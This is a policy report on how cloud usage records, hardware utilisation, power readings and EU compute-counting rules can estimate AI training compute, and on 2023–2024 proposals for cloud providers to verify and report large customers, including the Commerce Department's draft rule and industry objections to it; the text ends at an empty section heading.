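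**Idle time and restarts.** The six days before the developer switched the servers on account for 10% of the rental's chip-hours, and chips can also be idle after that. Large training runs stop when hardware fails, and restarting them takes time. For Beam, slow periods after restarts reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%. The same proportional loss would reduce the rental's 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP to 7.2 × 10^24. Even the 18% is an average over only the training steps that the chips carried out, so applying it to every billed hour could still overestimate the total.

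**Number format.** The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If the developer had trained with 8-bit numbers and achieved 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak, the rental would total about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with no change in the bill. The real increase would usually be smaller, because developers keep part of the calculation in longer formats and have more difficulty getting close to the 8-bit peak.

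Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's sales material gives the H100 a "sparse" 16-bit peak of about 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its "dense" peak of 989.5 trillion. Ordinary training doesn't use this feature, so an official who copied the sparse figure from the data sheet would double the estimate and put the rental above 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation over 24%.

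**Faulty formulas.** When a model's design changes, engineers have to write a new formula for operations per token, and they may not notice that the old one no longer fits. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an image and video model trained on 256 Nvidia GB200 chips. The developers' formula gave a utilisation of 26%, while an estimate from the chips' performance counters gave 34%. According to the paper, the way chips divide up their calculations should have caused a gap of only one or two percentage points. Counters can also mislead, because they include work the chip repeats to save memory, which MFU and the Commission's method leave out.

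**Shared clusters.** The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to a single model, but an account can contain many jobs. If the developer used a quarter of the rental for unrelated experiments, only 7.9 × 10^24 of the 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP estimated at 50% utilisation would have gone to the model. The account's total could also be too low if part of the model's training took place on another provider's machines.

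Even a single project can involve several kinds of work at once. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. One group of chips often generates the attempts, known as rollouts, while another updates the model. *ThunderSync* (2026), which proposes a faster way of doing this, measures utilisation only on the chips that update the model. Its figure includes the time those chips spend waiting for rollouts, but leaves out the operations and capacity of the chips that generate them. Suppose 1,024 of a customer's 4,096 rented chips update the model and 3,072 generate rollouts. A utilisation of 30% measured on the 1,024 chips would not cover the other 3,072, which account for three quarters of the bill.

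### Estimating from power readings

A provider that does not know a customer's utilisation might try to infer it from power draw, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. The provider can often read power draw without seeing the customer's code, but the readings have errors of their own.

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the power sensors built into more than 70 Nvidia chips. They ran a program that switched between high and low power at a controlled rate and, where they could, compared the readings from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, with those of an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time, and the chip could be drawing a very different amount of power during the other 75%. In one test, nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts for the same short program on an A100.

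Yang and colleagues also found an error of ±5%, rather than the ±5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation. On a chip that draws 700 watts, the reading can therefore be around 30 watts too high or too low. They reduced the error in energy readings by 35% on average, and by up to 65%, with better measurement practices, which they packaged as a software library. Nvidia's drivers have offered instantaneous readings since spring 2023, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that new values arrive only about ten times a second.

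These faults matter most to a researcher timing a program that runs for a fraction of a second. Over 60 days and 4,096 chips, many of the sampling errors should cancel out, unless the work rises and falls in step with the sensor's sampling. A provider could also avoid the chip's sensor by measuring power at the rack, although that measurement would include power used by fans and other equipment.

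The larger difficulty is estimating operations from power. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* covers only workloads limited by arithmetic, because its authors don't expect power to rise linearly with MFU when memory is the bottleneck. Power readings are therefore good evidence that 512 servers sat idle for six days, but much weaker evidence that the servers ran at 50% of peak rather than 40%.

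### The European Commission's method

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official instructions for calculating the amount of computing used. They are addressed to model developers, whom the EU's AI Act calls "providers". Cloud companies do not have to do the calculation.

A developer can choose between two methods. The hardware-based one is the formula above, which the European Commission writes as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of use in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results. In one example, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. A peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% give about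 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission does not prescribe 50%, but the choice matters because 50% puts the 4,096-chip rental above 10^25 FLOP, while the utilisation reported for Llama 3.1 puts it below.

The architecture-based method estimates training computation from the model's size and the amount of training data, without using hardware data. For many large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

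This shortcut is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam's developers, for example, counted only these active parameters. An outsider who used the total would overestimate the amount of computing.

A cloud provider can't use the second method, because it normally knows neither P nor D. But an official with access to both the provider and the developer can compare the results of the two methods, which Erben and colleagues suggest as one way of checking a developer's declaration. Suppose the developer in the 4,096-chip example claims to have trained a dense model of 120 billion parameters on 11.7 trillion tokens. That training would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which fits the invoice at 40% utilisation. If the developer had claimed only 5 trillion tokens, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the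 implied utilisation 17%. Beam's figures show that utilisation can be that low, so this would not prove the claim false, but the official would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

The developer also has to decide which operations to count. The European Commission generally wants the total to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Rollouts in reinforcement learning seem to count for the same reason. When a developer builds on or merges existing models, it must include the computing that went into them.

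A developer may leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something, and failed experiments whose results they discarded;
- generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training of a "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns to imitate, and of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during training;
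- repeated calculations that save memory.

A usage record doesn't separate any of these from the work that counts, so a provider's estimate for the whole account will tend to be higher than the developer's figure for one model, even if both report honestly. The estimate will be lower if the developer used chips elsewhere or started from a model someone else had trained.

### The 30% margin

The guidelines require an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete.

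If the developer reports 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the rental, the margin allows for a true figure anywhere from 5.9 × 10^24 to 1.09 × 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. The margin does not appear to raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, since it concerns the quality of the estimate. But a developer's estimate may fall just below the threshold because of a reasonable assumption about utilisation.

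A 30% margin is strict compared with what an outsider could achieve. In the GB200 example, the counters gave a result 31% above the formula's, even though the engineers had full access to their own model. A cloud provider with only a bill might assume 40% utilization when the true value was 20% or 55%. Even with no other errors, the true amount of computing would then be half the provider's estimate or more than a third above it.

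### Can the records be trusted?

The errors described so far are unintentional, but a provider could also deliberately charge for machine time it never supplied, and a customer could try to use more than it paid for. Bugs can have the same effects. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that found flaws at Amazon that gave customers free processor time, and flaws at Rackspace, another cloud company, that led to overcharging for storage.

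Computer scientists have worked on "verifiable resource accounting" since at least 2011, when Vyas Sekar and Petros Maniatis proposed it for cloud services. The aim is a usage record that the customer can check without trusting the provider. This is difficult on a virtual server because the software that divides a physical machine among customers is designed to hide the difference between the processor time and memory they seem to have and what they actually get. Jin, Seol and colleagues point this out in *Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting under a Vulnerable Hypervisor* and propose using hardware to do the accounting.

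A system called ALIBI puts an observer underneath the customer's virtual machine and uses a security chip to show that nobody has replaced it. Tople and colleagues object that the customer must still trust a very large amount of software, including the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They add that even with an accurate observer, a dishonest provider could use extra processor time by running the customer's program twice, feeding it the same input again, crashing and restarting it, or slowing it down. The observer would correctly record the extra time, and the customer would pay for it.

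VeriCount puts the meter inside the customer's program. Both run in a part of memory that Intel's SGX technology protects from the operating system, and other software stops the customer's code from altering the meter. The provider and customer agree beforehand on prices and on how many times the provider may restart a crashed program. Afterwards, an analyser checks the meter's record against the agreement. In tests with standard processor benchmarks and a web server, VeriCount slowed programs that already used SGX by 3.62% on average. It added 542 lines of code to the software that both sides have to trust.

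VeriCount could therefore prove, with modest overhead, that a known program run on known inputs used a certain amount of processor time, memory and network traffic. It did not measure work on GPUs and would not reveal who the customer was or whether they had machines elsewhere.

It also relies on the provider and the customer not conspiring. Tople and colleagues assume they won't, because one wants a higher bill and the other a lower one. That is reasonable for billing but may fail for regulation, because if both want to avoid a reporting threshold, they have the same reason to understate use. They could keep accurate accounts for payment and give officials a different version. An auditor could look for this by comparing the reports with invoices, bank payments and electricity bills, which would be harder to falsify all at once.

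### Metering on the chip

The chip could also count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key. Officials would then not have to guess utilisation or take the provider's word for the total. Chips can already produce signed statements of simpler facts, which is called attestation. An H100, for example, can attest to its identity and the version of its internal software, but this does not provide a trustworthy count of its operations.

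Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods of oversight in April 2026 and rated how close each was to practical use. He put cloud billing records in the top category, "currently deployable", and on-chip metering in the second-lowest, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

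The cheapest approach would adapt the counters that H100s already have for operations, memory access and power. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and they are accessible through the chip's internal software, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it could monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. A third proposal would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each checking a licence and reducing a usage allowance as the chip worked. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

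Ansari thinks such hardware can be useful even if someone could tamper with it, as long as tampering leaves evidence. He compares it to the seals and instruments that international nuclear inspectors use. He would use the existing counters where cloud providers cooperate, and save the sealed designs for agreements between governments that don't trust each other. Even a perfect counter would measure only the operations on one chip. An official would still have to know which chips were used for the same model, and which of their operations count under the law.

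## The argument for having providers identify and report large customers

Some researchers think that providers' records, despite their gaps, are enough to build public oversight on. Their argument has four premises:

1. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing power.
2. Developers rent much of that power from a few firms, which a government can easily identify.
3. Those firms already hold records that show who uses how much.
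4. Avoiding a reporting duty would cost a developer more than it would gain.

Therefore, a duty on providers to identify and report their largest customers would give governments useful oversight at low cost.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim made an early version of this argument in October 2023. They wanted US providers to verify any customer whose computing use reached roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By one estimate, GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train. Egan and Heim reasoned that a customer spending that much could afford the paperwork, and that only a handful of models would qualify at the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as training became more efficient or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

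For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of the beneficial owners. US rules defined a beneficial owner as anyone who had substantial control of a company or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

The provider would keep most of this information to itself and report only customers who fitted a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding, a request for far more computing than the leading models of the day had needed, and a place on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

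A customer's total computing use grows over time, so a provider can't always tell at the start who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached 100% without passing the identity checks, the provider would cut off its access. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use very little computing and a few use an enormous amount.

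In a comment to the US government that December, Heim and Egan supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order. They calculated that reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and that renting them would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the same rental would cost about $140 million to $210 million.

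With that cluster, the two warnings would come on the 31st and 49th days if the provider guessed the utilisation correctly. A cautious provider that assumed peak speed would issue the first warning on the 13th day. On the 25th, it would announce that the customer had crossed the threshold, when the true total was only 40% of the threshold. The 4,096-chip rental would not trigger the first warning even if the provider assumed peak speed, although it might produce a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

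Heim and Egan also wanted some information about smaller customers. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much computing they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small rentals by Chinese companies might mean that developers were dividing up their work to avoid being reported, or that they were sending small jobs abroad to free chips at home for training.

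Providers would also share information about customers close to the threshold. Otherwise, a developer could use 60% of the threshold at each of two providers, and neither would know that the total was 120%. A technique called private set intersection lets two firms compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both.

But competitors that exchange customer information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim pointed to a 2014 statement in which US authorities accepted the sharing of cyber threat information, and asked for similar guidance on computing. Providers could reduce the legal risk by sending the data only to the government, but then the government would hold more of it.

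### Record keeper, verifier and enforcer

In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave providers a larger part in regulation. They described their proposal as a concept that needed more legal and technical work. It had three main roles for providers, besides protecting customers' models from theft:

- **Record keeper:** The provider stores information about customers and their use of machines, so that officials can investigate an incident later.
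- **Verifier:** The provider checks what a customer has declared. If a developer says it trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider looks at whether the usage fits.
- **Enforcer:** The provider refuses, slows or stops a customer's computing. For example, it might not start a very large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

A provider could fill any of these roles without sending everything to the government. Heim and colleagues thought that in many cases it should hand over records only when it found a violation or received a lawful request. They compared some of the checks to selective tax audits. For very large training runs, however, regulators might require a report even if they didn't suspect a violation.

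Some of these roles are harder for providers than others. Providers already keep records and close accounts. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably also verify large customers' identities. But a provider can't block one particular model on a customer's machines unless it can see the customer's code or data.

Enforcement also makes measurement errors more harmful. If the cautious provider in the 48,000-chip example stopped the work on the 25th day, it would interrupt a customer that was well within the limit. Heim and colleagues suggested an appeals process. They also said the US government would need new legal powers for much of the scheme, because its emergency powers covered only foreign customers.

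### Premise 1: capable models need a great deal of computing

The premise still holds for developers at the frontier, which are large enough that a provider would easily notice them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. The largest developers have many times more. The 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's calculation are less than 3% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If all of OpenAI's capacity could work on one job at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in under two days.

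The premise is weaker for developers who catch up later. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. The estimates are too far apart to provide a timetable for lowering a threshold, but even the slow rate would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. Each time the government lowered the threshold, more customers would have to go through the checks, and the scheme would become more expensive.

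A developer can also save computing through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of someone else's larger one. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that, for models of up to 14 billion parameters, distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning and takes far fewer resources to train. That is good evidence for small models, but it doesn't show that distillation can reproduce the abilities of the largest ones.

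Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, takes even less computing. Ansari puts it at typically less than 1% of the computing used in pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24 operations, which 4,096 H100s could perform in about a week at 40% utilisation. A provider might have reported the original training, but if the developer then published the weights, the reporting duty would not reveal who modified them.

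Training thresholds also leave out inference, the computing that models use to answer questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that developers use about four times as much computing for inference as for training, and predicts that the difference will grow. It suggests estimating capability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, so each tenfold increase in inference raises the estimate by the same amount. A cloud provider would struggle to apply this formula because its bills don't separate training from inference, and a customer may do the two on different clouds.

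Existing rules have paid little attention to inference. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that every threshold regime it surveyed based its duties on training rather than inference. The later BIS rule, of November 2026, measures capacity instead. Egan and Heim deliberately left large-scale inference out of their scheme.

Barnett points out that if a model needs a lot of inference to become dangerous, it may have to run on large clusters that a government can monitor. But a finished frontier model can also run on a few GPUs, so a provider is more likely to notice a service with millions of users than one person misusing a copy of the model.

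Some critics reject computing thresholds altogether. Ansari quotes Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes fast. This is a strong objection to treating 10^26 as the point where danger begins, but a weaker one to a reporting duty, which is justified as long as the largest users are worth asking about. Egan and Heim accepted from the start that some smaller models, including ones relevant to biological and chemical weapons, would need other safeguards.

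### Premise 2: developers rent from a few identifiable firms

A few firms own most AI chips, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. This makes the chips easy to find, but an independent provider can report a developer as a customer only if the developer rents chips from it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, but Google and Meta train on their own chips.

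When a developer rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider is a second source of information. An official can compare the developer's declaration with the provider's invoice, and the two companies would have to cooperate to deceive the official. If Google trains a model on its own chips, the official has no outside invoice to compare with Google's report.

Some legally separate companies have closely linked interests. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples. They thought such companies had unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both partners would profit from faster AI development. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January of that year, but over competition rather than false reporting.

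Heim and colleagues suggested several ways to make up for the missing second source:

- rewards or protection for employees who report violations;
- direct inspections of data centres;
- licences for providers, with rules to keep them sufficiently independent of their customers;
- a register of sales and transfers of advanced chips.

A chip register would be the most useful of these for checking capacity, because the figures would come partly from the seller. It would not show what the owner did with the chips. Inspectors could learn more about that, but inspections would cost more and be more intrusive than requiring providers to keep billing records.

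Egan and Heim expected that the US government would also need new legal authority to cover companies' use of their own chips, since the 2021 order concerned foreign customers of cloud services. Without that authority, the scheme would place the heaviest duties on developers who rent computing and miss some of the largest developers in the world. It would give developers who can afford data centres another reason to build them.

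### Premise 3: providers already hold the necessary records

Providers have good records of machine time, but may never have asked who owns a customer. Egan and Heim thought ownership information would be easy to obtain because companies already give it to their banks. That is plausible for an established company, but the provider would still have to request and check the documents.

Usage records also don't show what the computing was for. Egan and Heim estimated that developing a model could take two to four times as much computing as the training itself, because developers run experiments and try again. An account that used 10^26 operations in total might therefore include a training run of 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 operations.

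If the reporting threshold applied to an account's total computing, it would cover many customers who had not used that much to train any single model. Applying the threshold to each model would exclude those customers, but the provider would have to rely on what the customer told it or on hardware readings that can be misleading.

The total still sets an upper limit, so billing records are more useful for ruling customers out than for proving that a large customer has done something reportable.

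Some proposed reports would require much more information than providers already record. Allison and Triolo noted that the reports proposed in the 2024 US draft would include information about customers' cybersecurity, including past breaches. Providers would probably have to get this information from their customers, so the claim that the records already exist does not apply to it.

### Premise 4: avoidance costs more than it gains

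Heim and colleagues argued that disguising work would usually slow it down, and that the loss might be too great for a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. They left regulators and providers to consider whether the penalties would be large enough to deter customers from doing so. Egan and Heim wanted substantial penalties for providers that deliberately broke the rules.

But neither proposal measured what avoidance would cost or what a developer might gain from it. Heim and colleagues asked for research on how far companies would go to avoid oversight. Banking history gives some reason for doubt. For more than a decade, US regulators did not enforce the rules for reporting cash transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, banks reported much more, but customers also tried harder to evade the rules. A developer that knows the threshold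 might divide its work among several providers to stay below it, and the premise fails if that becomes cheap.

### Customer confidentiality

Cloud providers promise not to look at their customers' work, and many customers would not use them otherwise. An AI developer's code, data and training methods are among its most valuable trade secrets. A competitor could infer that a new model was coming from just the size and date of an order. Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly if the rules significantly affected privacy, and compared the problem to the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI's demands for access to a phone.

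The usual reply to privacy concerns is to collect as little data as possible. Egan and Heim relied mainly on the type of chip, the number of hours and how the chips were connected, all of which a provider can record without reading code. Heim and colleagues added that European data protection law protects people much more strictly than companies, and that the scheme would cover a small number of large companies.

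Collecting minimal data answers the fear that providers will read customers' code. An order for 48,000 chips would still be commercially sensitive, so the government would have to restrict who could see the reports. Minimal data also limits oversight, because it shows officials the quantity of computing but gives them little evidence of its purpose.

### Government access to commercial data

Companies outside the United States may worry most about the US government. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that some European and Asian governments were already uneasy about depending on American clouds. Under the proposed rules, US officials could learn about a foreign company's AI plans and order a provider to cut the company off, without the company's own government understanding how they had reached that decision.

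A group of French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo thought the objection might partly reflect the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer. They also linked it to older disputes about US surveillance and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American authorities obtain data stored abroad.

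Allison and Triolo suggested that developers could report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed rules. US providers would confirm that a customer had notified its government, but would not routinely send details of foreign training runs to the US government. Heim and colleagues made a similar proposal for allies, in which the provider would report to the customer's home government.

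Either arrangement would meet much of the French objection, but it would make US oversight depend on other governments' willingness to collect the information and share it. It would work best between allies and would do little about customers in countries the United States does not trust, which are the main concern of its export controls.

### The cost to small providers

Compliance can be expensive. Heim and Egan cited an estimate that rules against financial crime cost banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. A large cloud company can spread such costs over many customers, but a new one can't. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the rules might keep smaller firms out of the market and give the largest providers even more power.

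Supporters reply that a high computing threshold would affect very few customers, whereas banks must check all of theirs. In late 2023, Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen developers that trained models at the relevant scale. A provider with 5,000 chips could not supply a 48,000-chip training cluster, so under the scheme it might only have to keep its ordinary bills. Heim and colleagues also wanted public agencies to help provide free software for the checks.

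The reply is convincing only while the threshold stays high. A customer crosses BIS's capacity threshold with 758 H100s, which would fit in 95 servers, and a fairly small provider could supply that many. If training gets cheaper and governments respond by also lowering a threshold for operations, more small providers will have customers to check. A lower threshold may be necessary to catch the models that worry officials, though it would raise costs.

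Some providers might also say that the duty is unnecessary because they already investigate anyone who wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Egan replied that companies have an incentive to do only what the law requires, and that common rules would produce consistent reports. A provider's own checks may confirm that a customer can pay without identifying who ultimately controls it.

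### Customers moving to foreign clouds

A customer that dislikes American rules can look for a provider elsewhere. If enough do, US companies lose business and the US government can no longer monitor the customers it wanted to. Heim and Egan also warned that American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese companies' use of American clouds partly for this reason, and preferred to restrict access to large amounts of computing for organisations on the Entity List.

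In their view, moving would be difficult at first. Laws about where companies may keep data and the need for fast connections to users tie some customers to particular places. Fast connections matter more for inference than for training, since no user is waiting for an answer while a model trains. A developer could train in one country and serve its users from another.

The longer-term answer is international agreement, for which both proposals took the Financial Action Task Force as a model. The Group of Seven, a forum of large advanced economies, created the task force in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. The task force has 40 recommendations, which member countries put into their own laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fail to protect the financial system adequately.

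Heim and colleagues doubted that governments would agree as readily about AI. Most want to stop organised crime, but some may see loose rules on computing as a way to attract investment, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. The United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the oversight rules. That would give other governments a strong reason to join, but it could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its allies stayed ahead in making chips.

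China would be the hardest country to include. Allison and Triolo thought that a global system would have to include China to be fully effective, and that China was more likely to accept rules negotiated among many countries than rules written by the United States.

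## Identifying the customer: the programmes proposed in 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report some of the AI models those customers trained. That August, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on companies operating very large computing clusters, whatever their customers' nationality. Neither took effect. Both had to settle who the customer is, which is difficult.

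### Four tasks under one name

"Know your customer" covers four tasks, and a provider can do one of them well and another badly.

Collecting an identity means asking for a name, an address and payment details. This is inexpensive but proves little, because the customer can type in anything. Verifying the identity means comparing those answers with evidence, such as a passport or a company register. Finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, takes more work because the provider may need shareholder records from several countries. The owner can also change soon after the check.

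The fourth task is to watch the account afterwards for new owners, strange logins or use that doesn't fit what the customer said. A shell company registered in Delaware last week can pass the first two tests with genuine documents, but may fail the third. Only the fourth can catch a customer who told the truth at the start and later lent the account to somebody else.

### Two orders and a late draft

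The department was following instructions from two presidents. In January 2021, President Trump ordered it to propose rules for verifying foreign customers and "special measures" for cutting off foreign attackers. The order gave the department 180 days, which ran out in July 2021, according to LexBlog, a legal news site. The department first asked the public for comments that September, according to an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the draft came more than two years later.

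By then President Biden's October 2023 order had added two more duties for providers. They would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and make sure foreign resellers verified their own customers. (The same order placed separate duties on AI developers.) The department put all the providers' duties into one draft. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) explains that draft.

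Two business groups objected to the combination. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, argued that the first order concerned the misuse of cloud services and the second mainly their legitimate use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also wanted two separate rules. The case for separate rules became stronger in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order and left his own in place. About half of the combined draft lost its presidential mandate as a result, which would not have happened to a separate rule on identity.

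### Who counts as a provider

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, would apply to any "US person" that offers infrastructure as a service. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, those companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. American resellers would also count as providers.

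The proposed rule would not cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order, and the department agreed. It seems an American cloud company could therefore have served foreign customers through a subsidiary abroad that owned its own machines, without checking those customers under the rule.

The proposal covered many services besides AI computing, including proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users. It set no minimum size for the providers that had to check identities or for the customers they had to check. The department considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers could use them to reach larger networks. A student in Paris with a free trial would have gone through the same kind of check as a foreign company renting 48,000 chips.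 Checking customers of every size makes sense for preventing cyberattacks, but for monitoring AI development it creates a great deal of work with almost no benefit.

### Opening an account

Each provider would write its own "customer identification programme", a set of procedures suited to its size and risks. For a foreign customer, the provider would record the details listed in the 2021 order, including a log of each access, except national identification numbers, which the department dropped as too burdensome. The provider would also have to find out where the customer would use the service from and, if the customer is a company, its country or state of registration and the names of its beneficial owners.

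A provider has to know which customers are foreign before it can apply special checks to them, so the draft included procedures for finding out whether every prospective customer and every beneficial owner was a US person. BSA objected that this would mean examining documents in several languages and searching for the owners of all customers, whatever their size or risk. The department believed that many providers already collected most of the information. However, commenters had told it in 2021 that providers normally required an email address and a payment method, which don't identify a customer's beneficial owners.

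The provider could verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The draft called for this check before the account was opened, but it also let providers set terms for using the account while the check continued. BSA asked the department to explicitly allow this access, arguing that foreign competitors would not make customers wait. Late verification could be useless against an attacker, who may need a server for only a few hours. Timing matters less for a developer negotiating for thousands of chips, who can wait a few days for the check to finish.

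The draft defined a beneficial owner as someone who owns at least 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it, the same test as other US rules. If five people own a company equally, none reaches 25%, and the provider has to decide who has substantial control. The department did not define the term and asked for comments on what it should mean.

BSA also thought it impractical to record where a customer would use the service, because employees of one company may log in from dozens of places at once. The objection is clearly right for a multinational, but the access log would still show roughly where the logins came from, unless the customer used a proxy.

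### After the account is open

Customers would have to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and the provider would have to recheck its information from time to time. It would keep the identity records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days. It argued that stored personal data attracts thieves, and that long retention would cause friction with allies whose laws favour keeping as little data as possible. If the developer in the 4,096-chip example closed its account on 20 March 2026, the last day of the rental, the provider would have the developer's identity records until March 2028 under the draft. Under BSA's proposal it would have to delete them by 18 June 2026, and an investigator who began work that autumn would have to rely on invoices. Ninety days looks very short given that, according to the 2021 order, the legal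 process was too slow to catch attackers.

The draft set weaker requirements for monitoring accounts than for the other three tasks. Providers would have to describe the tools they used to detect attacks and large training runs, but the department set no standard for those tools. It also left open whether providers should have to report warning signs.

### Yearly certificates and foreign resellers

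Once a year, each provider would certify to the department that it had reviewed and updated its programme. It would also report how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it used, how often it had failed to verify someone's identity, and how many foreign accounts were still unverified. The department could require the provider to supply a copy of its programme within ten days, inspect the provider's compliance and request an audit.

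BSA argued that customer totals would not help anyone find an attacker, and that collecting them would weaken US objections when other governments made similar demands. It wanted providers to report only significant changes to their programmes. BSA's first argument is right about finding a single attacker, but the number of unverified accounts is one of the few figures an official could use to tell whether a programme worked.

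A provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme. If the provider learned that the reseller had no such programme, or was making no honest effort to prevent attacks, it would have to take steps to close the account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. BSA replied that providers can't see into a reseller's systems and so can't judge its good faith. That is a fair objection to judging effort, but a provider can still ask to see the written programme. The department also wanted copies of resellers' written programmes.

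### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

A provider could be exempted from the identity programme if it set up an "abuse deterrence programme" and persuaded the Secretary of Commerce that it followed good security practice. Under the deterrence programme, the provider would look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and respond, for example by suspending the account. Willingness to help law enforcement and to share data with other providers would count in its favour. BSA and the Chamber preferred deterrence programmes over identity checks. BSA wanted a timetable for decisions, a right of appeal and, if possible, automatic exemption for firms with recognised security certificates.

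Good security practice may well stop more attacks than keeping a file of customers' names. But it would not help an export-control official find out who owned a well-behaved customer, so the exemption suited the draft's first purpose much better than the others. An exempt provider would still have had to report large training runs.

Under the special measures, the Secretary could ban or restrict accounts either for people in a country that was the source of a significant amount of abuse or for particular foreign persons with a pattern of it. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. The draft was inconsistent about when a measure would begin. The introduction said 30 days after publication, while the rule text had the Secretary impose the measure at once but gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act. Either delay would leave ample time for an attacker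 who can change servers in an afternoon, though the measures might still deter a reseller with a business to protect.

Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the 4,096-chip rental at $2 per chip-hour, the penalty could reach $23.6 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BSA considered the civil penalties sufficient and asked the department to drop the criminal ones.

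### The report on large training runs

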